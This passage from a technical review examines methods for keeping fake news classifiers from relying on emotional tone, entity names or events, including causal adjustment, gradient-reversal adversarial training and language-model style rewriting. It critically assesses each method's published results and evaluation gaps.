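They call U unobserved, which is a further difficulty. According to *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of such methods, researchers must first identify the confounder and its distribution, and backdoor adjustment is hard to apply directly when the confounder is unobserved.

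On a more favourable reading, U is the writer's purpose, and the LIWC categories roughly measure it. Someone who wants a post to spread may both invent the story and choose alarming words. The writer's purpose would then exist before the text and be a real common cause of its wording and its falsehood. Chen and colleagues leave room for this reading, since they say LIWC only approximates U and a better dictionary might improve the results.

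On this view, the average substitutes for an experiment in which every story appears in every writing style. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) defends a similar adjustment for photographs. The ideal dataset would show people expressing every emotion in every setting, but nobody can collect it, so the method averages over groups of settings instead.

This is a reasonable goal for a fake news classifier, but CCD's formula does not achieve it. The formula's average never combines a story with a different manner of writing, because every term uses the same text vector. Scoring several rewrites of the same article and averaging the scores would be closer to the imagined experiment, as long as the rewrites kept the facts. Even then, the classifier would lose some real evidence if a writer's purpose affects both tone and truth.

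For the Twitter data, the event is a better candidate for the confounder because it influences both the words and the labels, and the dataset records it separately. Hurricane Sandy accounts for 85% of the tweets in the training set that Boididou and colleagues describe, and nine of the 11 events have only fake tweets. One of the nine is the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370, for which the researchers found no authentic images. Words of fear or grief about the missing plane are associated with the fake label because of how the researchers collected the data. Adjusting for the event would still reveal little about these nine events, since they have no real tweets to compare with the fake ones.

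### A later version for video

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention*, extended the approach to short videos. Their system, CIMDD, adjusts for 20 LIWC categories. It uses the same approximation as CCD but multiplies each category's vector by the number of words from that category in the item. It also has two other components, one for images and one for the combination of video and sound.

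On a temporal split of FakeSV, a collection of Chinese news videos, the text adjustment alone raised the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 74.3% to 77.5%. Removing it from the full system lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.0%, a larger drop than removing either of the other components caused. In one example, a classifier without the adjustments labelled a real item fake after giving heavy weight to words such as "Breaking" and "casualties", while CIMDD labelled it correctly. Liu and colleagues do not report recall for real videos separately, so their scores do not show whether false alarms fell overall.

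It is also unclear whether CIMDD corrects for emotional words at all. Multiplying by the word counts gives the classifier direct information about how many emotional words an item contains. Giachanou and colleagues gave their emoCred classifier similar information because they considered emotion a useful clue. CIMDD's gains could come from using emotion in the same way rather than from correcting for it. The reversed-tone test by Wan and colleagues would help settle this.

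## Adversarial training that hides topics, names or labels

CCD and CIMDD adjust a classifier's score but leave the emotional words in the text vector used to compute it. Adversarial training changes the vector. A second network, called a discriminator or adversary, learns to use the vector to predict something the classifier should ignore, such as which event an article covers. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the vector helps predict the label but does not help the discriminator.

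### How gradient reversal works

The discriminator's weights change to reduce its own cross-entropy loss, L_event. The encoder's weights change to reduce

L_label − λ × L_event

where L_label is the loss for the real-or-fake label and λ sets how much hiding the event matters. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the discriminator makes more mistakes.

In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer, a simple way to train the encoder and discriminator against each other at the same time. The layer sits between the two and passes the encoder's vector on unchanged. During training, it multiplies the gradients of the discriminator's loss by −λ before they reach the encoder.

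Suppose the encoder represents Marlow's name by a single number, 0.5. A fake story about an election mentions Marlow. The label network multiplies the number by 2, which gives a logit of 1.0 and a 73% probability that the story is fake. The discriminator multiplies it by 3, which gives a logit of 1.5 and an 82% probability that the story is about the election. A larger number would reduce both losses, because the slope with respect to the number is −0.538 for the label loss and −0.547 for the discriminator's loss. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1.

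| Training | Slope the encoder receives | New value of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.538 | 0.554 |
| Reversal, λ = 1 | −0.538 + 0.547 = 0.009 | 0.499 |
| Reversal, λ = 2 | −0.538 + 1.094 = 0.556 | 0.444 |

Ordinary training increases the model's reliance on the name, while reversal keeps that reliance steady or reduces it. In the same step, the discriminator's weight rises from 3 to about 3.01, so it gets slightly better at recognising the election from what remains. Reversal doesn't affect a clue unrelated to the event, such as a missing source, so training strengthens that clue as usual.

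"Adversarial training" can also mean training on articles altered to fool the classifier, which the next section covers. *Structure-adaptive Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (2025) uses the term for a way of making a classifier's representations more diverse. Neither method hides a particular kind of information.

### Hiding the event

In *EANN*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) applied gradient reversal to posts with text and images. Their discriminator assigns each post to one of the training events. They used a clustering program to group the Weibo posts into events. No event appears in both the training and test data. They set λ to 1 without tuning it.

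The false-alarm rates in the table are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset | Event discriminator | Accuracy | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | No | 0.648 | 49.8% | 15% |
| Twitter | Yes | 0.715 | 63.8% | 18% |
| Weibo | No | 0.795 | 79.5% | 20% |
| Weibo | Yes | 0.827 | 81.2% | 16% |

On Weibo, the discriminator reduced both kinds of error. On Twitter, it helped EANN catch many more fakes but also raised false alarms.

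The Twitter result is weaker evidence than the Weibo result that hiding the event works. Most of the tweets concern Hurricane Sandy, so a discriminator could do well by always predicting that event, and the encoder has few other events from which to learn what fake posts have in common. A text-only version of the classifier had an accuracy of 0.532 on Twitter, lower than the roughly 0.57 that labeling every tweet fake would give. On Weibo, the text-only version reached 0.763, and adding the discriminator improved it further.

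Hiding the event should make the classifier rely less on names that occur in only one event. It should have less effect on a name like Donald Trump's, which appears in stories about many events and so is less useful for telling them apart. EANN may therefore leave much of the entity bias for the most famous people. Zhu and colleagues combined ENDEF with a version of EANN that hides the year instead, which has a similar limit for people who stay in the news for years.

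### Hiding the label from the claim and the evidence

Classifiers that compare a claim with evidence from search results often do almost as well with only one of the two. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* reports that BERT's macro F1 on PolitiFact claims was 0.626 with the claim alone, 0.641 with the evidence alone and 0.653 with both. Its method, dual adversarial learning (DAL), penalises the encoder when the claim or the evidence alone is enough to predict the label.

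DAL uses two discriminators, both of which predict "real" or "fake". One receives the average of the claim's word vectors, and the other receives the average for each piece of evidence. They receive these vectors before the classifier has compared the claim with the evidence. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the classifier fixed and train both discriminators to predict the label.
2. Keep the discriminators fixed and train the classifier to reduce L_label − α × L_claim − β × L_evidence.

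If most training claims about Marlow are fake, the claim discriminator learns to use the name to predict the label. The next step pushes the encoder to represent the name without indicating that the claim is fake. The classifier can still use the name when it compares the claim with the evidence. DAL needs no list of names, events or emotional words, because it penalises any wording that predicts the label by itself.

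The researchers added DAL to four classifiers and tested them on claims from a different fact-checking site or on new topics from the same site. They also tested EANN's approach on the same classifiers. The table gives the average macro F1 of the four classifiers.

| Training data | Test data | No debiasing | EANN | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | PolitiFact | 0.530 | 0.542 | 0.568 |
| PolitiFact | Snopes | 0.548 | 0.557 | 0.576 |
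| PolitiFact | PolitiFact, new topics | 0.603 | 0.610 | 0.644 |
| Snopes | Snopes, new topics | 0.622 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

DAL improved all 16 combinations of classifier and test, by an average of 3.7 points. In the same study, EANN's approach gained 1.2 points, about the same as the methods based on subtraction and product of experts. When the test claims came from the other site, the claim discriminator alone added 2.1 points, the evidence discriminator alone added 1.9, and together they added 3.3.

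These gains do not show that the classifiers had learned to compare claims with evidence. Repeating the study's tests after DAL training with only the claim or only the evidence could have checked this. If DAL works as intended, the classifiers should score much lower on those tests than when they are given both.

DeClare, one of the four classifiers, did best on PolitiFact claims with α and β both set to 0.001, the lowest value tried, yet its macro F1 still rose from 0.533 to 0.581. A penalty this small would normally change the encoder very little, so some other difference in training may also have contributed to the gain.

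### Hiding the dataset but keeping emotion

Choudhry, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion-guided Cross-domain Fake News Detection using Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, treat emotion as information to keep. Their discriminator predicts whether an article comes from the labelled training dataset or the dataset they will test on, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to hide this difference. The encoder also learns to predict each article's emotion, using labels from an automatic emotion classifier.

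This requires articles from the new dataset during training, although not their real-or-fake labels.

The table gives accuracy with a set of six basic emotions: joy, surprise, anger, sadness, disgust and fear. FakeNewsAMT contains news on six subjects, including business, sport and politics.

| Training data | Test data | Neither addition | Emotion task | Dataset hidden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
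| FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | 0.420 | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.540 |
| Celebrity | FakeNewsAMT | 0.432 | 0.471 | 0.395 | 0.501 |
| PolitiFact | GossipCop | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.698 |
| Celebrity | GossipCop | 0.488 | 0.501 | 0.525 | 0.555 |
| FakeNewsAMT | GossipCop | 0.451 | 0.652 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| FakeNewsAMT | PolitiFact | 0.363 | 0.450 | 0.621 | 0.704 |

Hiding which dataset an article came from raised accuracy in five of the six tests and lowered it in one, from 0.432 to 0.395. Choudhry and colleagues attribute the drop to the encoder matching the wrong groups of articles, for instance real ones in one dataset with fake ones in the other. The discriminator can't prevent this because the new articles have no labels. Adding the emotion task to this training helped in five of the six tests. With a different set of eight emotions, it helped in five and made no difference in the sixth.

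Choudhry and colleagues conclude that emotions generalise across domains. That would conflict with Wan and colleagues' counts, where the link between tone and label varied between datasets. But the combined system also learns to predict the emotions of unlabelled articles from the test domain, so some of the gain could come from extra training on that kind of text. Testing a different task on the same articles, such as predicting their length, would help separate the two explanations.

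Accuracy is also a poor measure here. About 76% of GossipCop's articles are real, so if the test set had the same mix, labeling every article real would beat all but two of the GossipCop scores in the table. The gains could partly reflect a greater tendency to label articles real. Choudhry and colleagues do not report recall or false alarms, which would show whether this happened.

### Hiding the tone

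*A Multi-Reading Habits Fusion Adversarial Network for Multi-Modal Fake News Detection* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) presents MHFAN, a system that uses gradient reversal to hide both the event and the sentiment of a post. A separate program labels each post as positive, neutral or negative, and a discriminator learns to predict that label.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Accuracy | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate |
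|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Neither | 0.819 | 79.6% | 14.2% |
| Twitter | Both | 0.840 | 81.3% | 11.3% |
| Weibo | Neither | 0.858 | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Weibo | Both | 0.905 | 93.1% | 12.3% |

MHFAN caught more fakes and flagged fewer genuine posts on both datasets with its two discriminators than without them. But Wang and Zhang removed both at once, so the gains may come entirely from hiding the event. They also did not test MHFAN on posts with a reversed tone, where hiding sentiment should matter most.

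The MHFAN paper's comparison with EANN on Twitter is unfair to EANN. It lists EANN's accuracy as 0.648, but Wang and colleagues published that score for the version without an event discriminator. The full version scored 0.715, still well below MHFAN's 0.840.

Even if the sentiment discriminator works, it doesn't target emotional words directly. "Police said a man murdered his neighbour" could receive a neutral label, and then hiding sentiment would do little to change how the encoder represents "murdered". A discriminator that predicted whether a post contained a violent word would be more direct, but it would also make it harder for the encoder to represent what a true report of a murder claims.

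### When the hidden information is useful

Hiding the event a post is about can also force the encoder to hide whether the post is fake. Suppose the training data contain 100 posts about an earthquake, 90 of them fake, and 100 about a concert, ten of them fake. An ideal encoder might produce a vector that perfectly separates fake posts from real ones and contains no other trace of the event. A discriminator could still guess "earthquake" for every fake post and "concert" for every real one, and be right 90% of the time. Reducing its accuracy to chance, 50%, would require removing the distinction between fake and real.

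The choice of λ determines how far training goes in this direction. The conflict is severe in the MediaEval Twitter data, where most training events have only fake tweets. If every event had the same share of fakes, knowing the label would not help identify the event. Researchers could equalize the shares by selecting which posts to train on, but not for events that have no real posts.

The same applies to names. If Marlow is a frequent target of hoaxes, any good evidence of fakeness will also help a discriminator predict that a story is about Marlow. DAL has a different form of this problem because it hides the label itself. A reader can tell without a search that a claim that someone lived to 200 is almost certainly false, but DAL penalises the encoder for making this detectable from the claim alone.

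### Why a failed discriminator is not proof

During EANN's training, the discriminator's loss first fell, then rose and levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training gradually removed information about the event. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that this inference is unreliable.

"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data" trained classifiers to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while training the encoder to hide the author's race, gender or age. The study inferred race from dialect and location. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, the study froze the encoder and trained a new network, called an attacker, to recover the attribute from the encoder's vectors.

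| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Hiding gender lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.6 points, even though the original discriminators' accuracy was around 50% in every case, which suggested complete success. In the first row, the attacker, which had the same design as the discriminator and used the same data, was 56.0% accurate, compared with 49.0% for the discriminator. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%.

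One possible reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the discriminator learns. Suppose a positive number in the vector means "election" at first. Once the discriminator has learned this, reversal pushes the encoder to make the number negative for election stories. The discriminator is wrong until it adapts, and then the meaning can flip again. Its average accuracy could stay near 50% even though the number always distinguishes election stories from others. An attacker trained on a frozen encoder can learn what the number means because the meaning no longer changes.

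Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger discriminators, higher values of λ and several discriminators at once. Five discriminators reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the classifier could not learn its main task. Setting λ to 5 reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%. No setting removed all the information in every case.

The information about race that remained after adversarial training was often in rare words. The words in tweets where the attackers consistently recovered the author's race were significantly less common than those in tweets where the attackers' predictions looked random. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates during adversarial training. Many names are also rare, including Lionel Messi's in the Weibo training posts, so adversarial training may do little to change how an encoder represents them.

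### Is the remaining information used?

An attacker can recover information that the classifier never uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, therefore propose measuring how the unwanted feature affects the classifier's predictions. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − a / a*|

where a is the classifier's accuracy on items that break the usual pattern, and a* is the accuracy on the same items of a "clean" classifier that does not use the feature. If Marlow's name usually accompanies fake stories, these items are the real stories that mention Marlow and the fake ones that do not. Training only on stories without the name would produce a clean classifier. If the ordinary classifier is right on 60% of the pattern-breaking items and the clean one on 80%, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that the classifier does as well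 as the clean one.

In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues that most resembles hiding emotional words, a classifier had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicted the first. The unwanted feature was the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets, where the attribute to hide was the author's gender or race.

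Adversarial training could even introduce a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that did not rely on negation words, and adversarial training made it use them. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that the discriminator can be no more accurate on a vector that depends on the unwanted feature than on one that does not. The vector that depends on the feature can also separate the main classes by a wider margin, so training may produce it instead.

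*BLIND* (2022), which presents a method for reducing bias without demographic labels, reports that an initial attempt at adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical". It also cites later removal methods that leave less information for an attacker to recover. One family of these methods, null-space projection, repeatedly trains a simple probe to find the unwanted feature and deletes the direction in the vector that the probe used. Kumar and colleagues found that this can also delete evidence for the main task. In the sentence-pair experiment, whenever negation was correlated with the label, repeated projection eventually reduced a clean classifier to guessing.

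The studies of EANN, DAL and MHFAN, and the study by Choudhry and colleagues, evaluate their methods mainly by accuracy and F1. They do not report tests with a newly trained attacker or a measure like the spuriousness score. Their gains on new events or datasets are therefore better evidence that the training helped than that it hid the intended information.

Kumar and colleagues suggest training the classifier to represent two texts in the same way when they differ only in the unwanted feature. This method does not rely on a discriminator to find the feature, but someone has to produce altered texts that keep everything else the same.

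## Rewriting articles to remove emotional and stylistic cues

A language model can at least approximate the altered texts that Kumar and colleagues call for by rewriting an article in another tone. If the neutral and sensational versions make the same claims, they should get the same label, so training a classifier on both makes tone less useful for predicting the label.

Suppose a training set has 100 fake articles, 80 of them sensational, and 100 genuine articles, 20 of them sensational. Then 80% of the sensational articles are fake. Adding a neutral and a sensational rewrite of every article gives 180 sensational fake articles and 120 sensational genuine ones, which lowers that share to 60%. Training on the rewrites alone would lower it to 50%, so tone would no longer predict the label.

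SheepDog and AdStyle use rewritten articles only in training, and classify new articles without rewriting them. SMF and AdSent convert every article to a plainer form, both in training and when classifying new articles.

### Training for the same verdict in every style

For each of SheepDog's training articles, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a reliable style ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one in an unreliable style ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the original article and adds a style loss, which grows as the verdicts on the rewrites move away from the verdict on the original. If p is the probability of fake for the original and q the probability for a rewrite, the difference between them is

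D = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

and the style loss is the average of D over the two rewrites. When p is 0.9, D is 0.37 for a rewrite that scores 0.5 and only 0.04 for one that scores 0.8. A classifier that gave every article the same score would have no style loss at all, so training still needs the cross-entropy loss to keep the verdicts accurate.

SheepDog also learns to predict which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in each fake article. Genuine articles automatically count as having no faults, so this task partly repeats the real-or-fake label.

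To test SheepDog, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite genuine articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and fake ones in the style of CNN. The table gives macro F1. The last column is for a version of SheepDog trained without the rewrites.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | SheepDog, original | RoBERTa, attacked | SheepDog, attacked | No rewrites, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
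| GossipCop | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.710 |
| LUN | 0.821 | 0.930 | 0.525 | 0.856 | 0.533 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the rewrites. Removing the fault-prediction task instead lowered the attacked scores by less than one point.

The very large gain on LUN is hard to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute it partly to the training and test articles coming from different outlets, but they also describe their LUN split as random, which would put the same outlets in both sets. The gain also depended on the choice of tones. With "sensational" as the only unreliable style, SheepDog scored about 0.86 on the attacked LUN articles, but with "emotionally triggering" it scored about 0.77. Training on one kind of excited writing may therefore protect only partially against another.

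### Searching for difficult styles

Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, argue that a classifier can memorise a fixed set of styles. Their method, AdStyle, looks for styles that the current classifier handles badly. Each of its ten training rounds has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones.
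2. GPT-3.5 applies each new instruction to 30 training articles, and the classifier scores the results.
3. The program chooses three instructions that confuse the classifier, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the training set in the three chosen styles, and the classifier trains on the rewrites and the originals.

An instruction's score is |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess. Lower scores are better, so an AUC far below 0.5 counts against an instruction. Park and colleagues want to avoid such instructions because rewriting that reverses the classifier's verdicts may have disrupted the content.

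Scores based on only 30 articles are imprecise. If half are fake, the AUC of a classifier that guesses has a standard error of about 0.11, so the program can't reliably distinguish a very confusing instruction from a fairly confusing one. This may be why careful selection added little. On attacked PolitiFact articles, choosing three of the proposed instructions at random lowered the average AUC only from 0.940 to 0.930. Withholding the earlier scores from GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.883.

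The table gives the average AUC over four attacks, each of which rewrote the test articles in the style of one news outlet.

| Dataset | Plain classifier | ENDEF | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| GossipCop | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Constraint | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

AdStyle's advantage was largest when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training set, it scored 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653.

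GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so the classifiers might only have adapted to its prose. Park and colleagues checked this by having another language model, Gemini-Pro, write the attacks on PolitiFact articles. AdStyle scored 0.912, SheepDog 0.890 and the plain classifier 0.831, so most of the benefit does not depend on the attacker using GPT-3.5. Park and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates.

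### Summaries and neutral versions

SMF, the method of Wan and colleagues, rewrites texts before both training and prediction. One version paraphrases the text, another summarises its facts, and a third makes its tone neutral. Wan and colleagues tested all three on the items to which they had added a tone, where the pairing of tone and label swaps between training and testing. They ran similar tests with formality, vocabulary and the supposed age or gender of the author. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets. Without any added cue, this accuracy was 78.1%.

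| Added cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tone | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formal or informal style | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

In the test of positive and negative tone, summarizing the articles raised accuracy from 9.1% to 40.0%. That is still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so traces of the tone must have survived the rewriting.

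In one published example, Wan and colleagues started from positive and negative versions of a post about young men cleaning up after a riot. In the summary of the positive version, the men are "involved in restoring order", while in the summary of the negative one they are "forced to clean up" after "destruction and chaos". A classifier can still learn to infer the original tone from these words.

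Combining two kinds of rewriting removes more of the emotional and stylistic cues than using either alone. On AntiVax, a collection of vaccine tweets, DeBERTa's accuracy with the added tone was 44.8% after neutral rewriting, 58.0% after summarising and 69.2% after neutral rewriting followed by summarising.

The remaining traces should mislead a classifier less in ordinary data, where tone is only weakly correlated with the label. But Wan and colleagues tested SMF only with added cues, not with the natural differences in tone they had measured in the same datasets.

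Rewriting can also lower accuracy when there is little to remove. Language models mostly failed to imitate an author's age or gender, so those tests had almost no false cues, and SMF lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting may slightly change whether a text is true. It may also drop details that the classifier was using.

### Training and predicting on neutral text

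Neutralising articles only at prediction time is unreliable. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that it made LLaMA miss more fake articles, and Lai found that rewriting gossip as hard news did not reduce false alarms. But in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found that objective and neutral rewrites slightly raised the accuracy of three language models on GossipCop. The effect may depend on the rewriting instructions and how researchers ask for the verdict.

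Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore train their system, AdSent, on neutral text. A language model neutralises every training article, and LLaMA-3.1-8B learns to classify the neutral versions as "fake" or "real". AdSent also neutralises each new article before classifying it.

On neutralised PolitiFact articles, AdSent's macro F1 was 0.878, compared with 0.830 for SheepDog and 0.593 for LLaMA without training. AdSent flagged four of the 45 genuine articles as fake, while SheepDog flagged 14. However, AdSent caught only 38 of the 45 fakes, while SheepDog caught 44.

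On GossipCop, AdSent had a macro F1 of 0.783 and SheepDog only 0.396, because SheepDog labelled nearly every neutralised article as fake. AdSent's published GossipCop results are slightly inconsistent. The paper's text gives the macro F1 as 0.786, and the reported accuracy doesn't match the recall figures for a test set with equal numbers of real and fake articles.

This comparison favours AdSent in two ways. AdSent was trained on neutral rewrites like those in the test, while SheepDog was trained on rewrites that GPT-3.5 produced under different instructions. AdSent also uses a language model with eight billion parameters, many times the size of RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues did not train the same LLaMA model on the original articles, so it is unclear how much of AdSent's advantage comes from training on neutral text.

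They also tested AdSent on Wu and colleagues' PolitiFact attacks, in which genuine articles imitate tabloids and fake ones imitate CNN or *The New York Times*. AdSent's macro F1 was 0.844 to 0.877, compared with 0.799 to 0.824 for SheepDog. The improvement came from catching more fakes, as the two made a similar number of errors on genuine articles. AdSent mislabeled as fake ten of the 45 genuine articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and eight in the style of *The Sun*, while SheepDog averaged eight or nine for both.

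Tahmasebi and colleagues attacked other classifiers by giving genuine articles a negative tone and fake ones a positive tone, but they did not report AdSent's score under this attack, which is the most relevant test.

### Joyful hoaxes and angry news

In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. ENDEF, one of the classifiers they tested, aims to remove entity bias. Its accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 88.9% on the original articles to 73.3% on the joyful ones.

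The table shows estimates of the errors behind such changes, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The calculation treats ENDEF's F1 as the score for the fake class, an assumption that fits the PolitiFact scores exactly.

| Dataset | Articles per class | Version | Fakes caught | Genuine articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 45 | Original | 38 | 3 |
| | | Joyful | 23 | 2 |
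| | | Angry | 40 | 11 |
| GossipCop | 792 | Original | 402 | 117 |
| | | Joyful | 256 | 48 |
| | | Angry | 447 | 154 |
| LUN | 750 | Original | 466 | 51 |
| | | Joyful | 624 | 232 |
| | | Angry | 673 | 322 |

Rewriting articles to sound joyful made ENDEF miss many more fakes on PolitiFact and GossipCop, while making them sound angry led it to flag more genuine articles as fake. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, but the pattern was the same on GossipCop, which has 1,584. On LUN, both emotions led ENDEF to flag many more genuine articles. With joy, the share of genuine LUN articles it flagged rose from about 7% to 31%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because it also caught more fakes.

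This suggests that correcting for names does not remove emotion bias, as expected of a method that doesn't address emotional language. But Guo and colleagues did not test standard ENDEF, because they also gave it background notes on each article. They also didn't test a plain classifier, so their study can't show whether ENDEF reduces or increases emotion bias. Park and colleagues did test a plain classifier in their style attacks, and ENDEF scored lower than it on PolitiFact and higher on their other two datasets.

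SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact also fell, from 88.8% to 76.1% when articles were rewritten to sound joyful and to 71.7% when they were rewritten to sound happy. Its training included articles rewritten to be "sensational" and "emotionally triggering", but this did not fully prepare it for cheerful ones. The joy and happiness instructions are nearly identical, yet their results differ by four articles, so a difference of that size between methods on this test set is weak evidence that one method is better.

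Guo and colleagues' own system builds on SheepDog and also uses the background notes, which they call explanations. GPT-4o writes each one from the original article, in response to a request for extra information. The system uses attention to find the parts of the explanation that bear on each token of the article, and a gate sets how much of this to use:

R = g × E + (1 − g) × N

N is the token's vector from the article, E is the matching information from the explanation, and g is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1. Where g is 0.3, 30% of the result comes from the explanation and 70% from the article.

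| Test articles | SheepDog | With explanations, no gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, joy | 76.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| PolitiFact, happiness | 71.7% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| LUN, joy | 85.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| LUN, happiness | 87.4% | 84.3% | 88.6% |

On joyful PolitiFact articles, the full system labelled about one more article correctly than SheepDog. On LUN, adding explanations without the gate lowered accuracy. Removing the gate also removes an extra training loss that brings each article's vector closer to that of its explanation, so the gate may not account for all of the difference between the versions with and without it.

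The explanations also leak information about the unaltered article. A platform that received a joyful hoax would not have the calmer original, so it could only generate an explanation from the joyful text. GPT-4o might also know some of these old stories from its training and mention facts that reveal whether they are true. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may be unavailable in practice. Generating the explanations from the altered articles would make the test fairer.

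### Does rewriting preserve the truth?

All of these methods assume that an article's label still applies after the article is rewritten. A fake article used by Wu and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. Its headline claimed that the police had "busted" a president's daughter at a party, although the article itself said she had left before they arrived. In GPT-3.5's "objective and professional" version, the headline says only that her recent activities "raise concerns". The rewrite removed the false claim from the headline, but the article is still labeled "fake".

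Rewriting a post in neutral language can also make a false claim look better sourced. One of Wan and colleagues' examples is a hoax post that presents a photograph of a shark on a freeway with the words "Believe it or not". Llama 3 made the post cheerful, and a second rewrite made it neutral. In the final version, someone had spotted a shark there "according to reports". This wording also changes the claim, since a statement about what was reported can be true even if the reports are wrong.

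Wu and colleagues checked whether objective rewrites kept the original article's main claim. The original supported the rewrite's main claim in 86% of cases on GossipCop and 89% on LUN, and the rewrite supported the original's main claim about as often. GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites, extracted the claims and judged the matches, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. They did not check the sensational and emotional versions, where exaggeration is more likely.

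Wan and colleagues asked human judges whether the two texts in each of 200 pairs described the same facts, and the judges were right 87% to 94% of the time. Half of the pairs matched an original with its rewrite, and the other half were unrelated texts, which are easy to tell apart. If the judges made no mistakes on the unrelated pairs, they accepted only 74% to 88% of the rewrites as factually the same. Some of the rewrites were made with an open-ended instruction that often caused the model to invent details, so the figures don't apply directly to SMF's summaries and neutral versions.

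Refusals can also reveal an article's label. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to write as a person of a certain age or gender, it often replied that it would not rewrite misinformation. If such replies stay in the data, a classifier could score well by recognising them instead of judging the article.

### The cost of rewriting every article

SheepDog and AdStyle use rewritten articles only during training. With GossipCop's roughly 6,300 training articles, SheepDog needs about 12,700 rewrites. AdStyle needs about 190,000 if it rewrites the whole set in three styles in each of its ten rounds, plus 9,000 to test the proposed instructions.

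SMF and AdSent also need a rewrite of every article they classify. The PolitiFact articles in Wan and colleagues' data average about 1,090 words, so a platform that neutralised 5,000 such articles a day would have to generate about 5.5 million words. Summaries would be shorter and take less computation. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran their rewriting experiments only once because generating the long texts and checking their facts took so much time.

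Rewriting only the articles a classifier is unsure about would save work, but might miss the ones that most need it. Singh and colleagues tested three language models on articles rewritten in SheepDog's four tones and measured the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Objective and neutral versions widened the gap by at most 0.10, while sensational and emotional ones widened it by 0.22 to 0.40. Accuracy on the sensational and emotional versions fell to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The models were often wrong about emotional articles without being much less confident. Singh and colleagues caution that all the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose emotional writing may be unusually uniform, and that such texts might make the models worse at any task.

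A platform could instead use a sentiment program that needs little computing power to choose only emotional articles for rewriting. But if fake articles are emotional more often than genuine ones, most of the rewritten articles will be fake. Signs of machine writing would then predict the label, and a classifier would use them as a shortcut in place of emotional words.

### When tone is part of the deception

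Rewriting an article in neutral language can remove the part that misleads. Suppose three pupils have flu and a website reports that a "deadly plague" is tearing through their school. A neutral version might say only that three pupils are ill. A classifier could correctly accept that sentence, and a platform using the classifier would then approve the original article, which misled and frightened parents.

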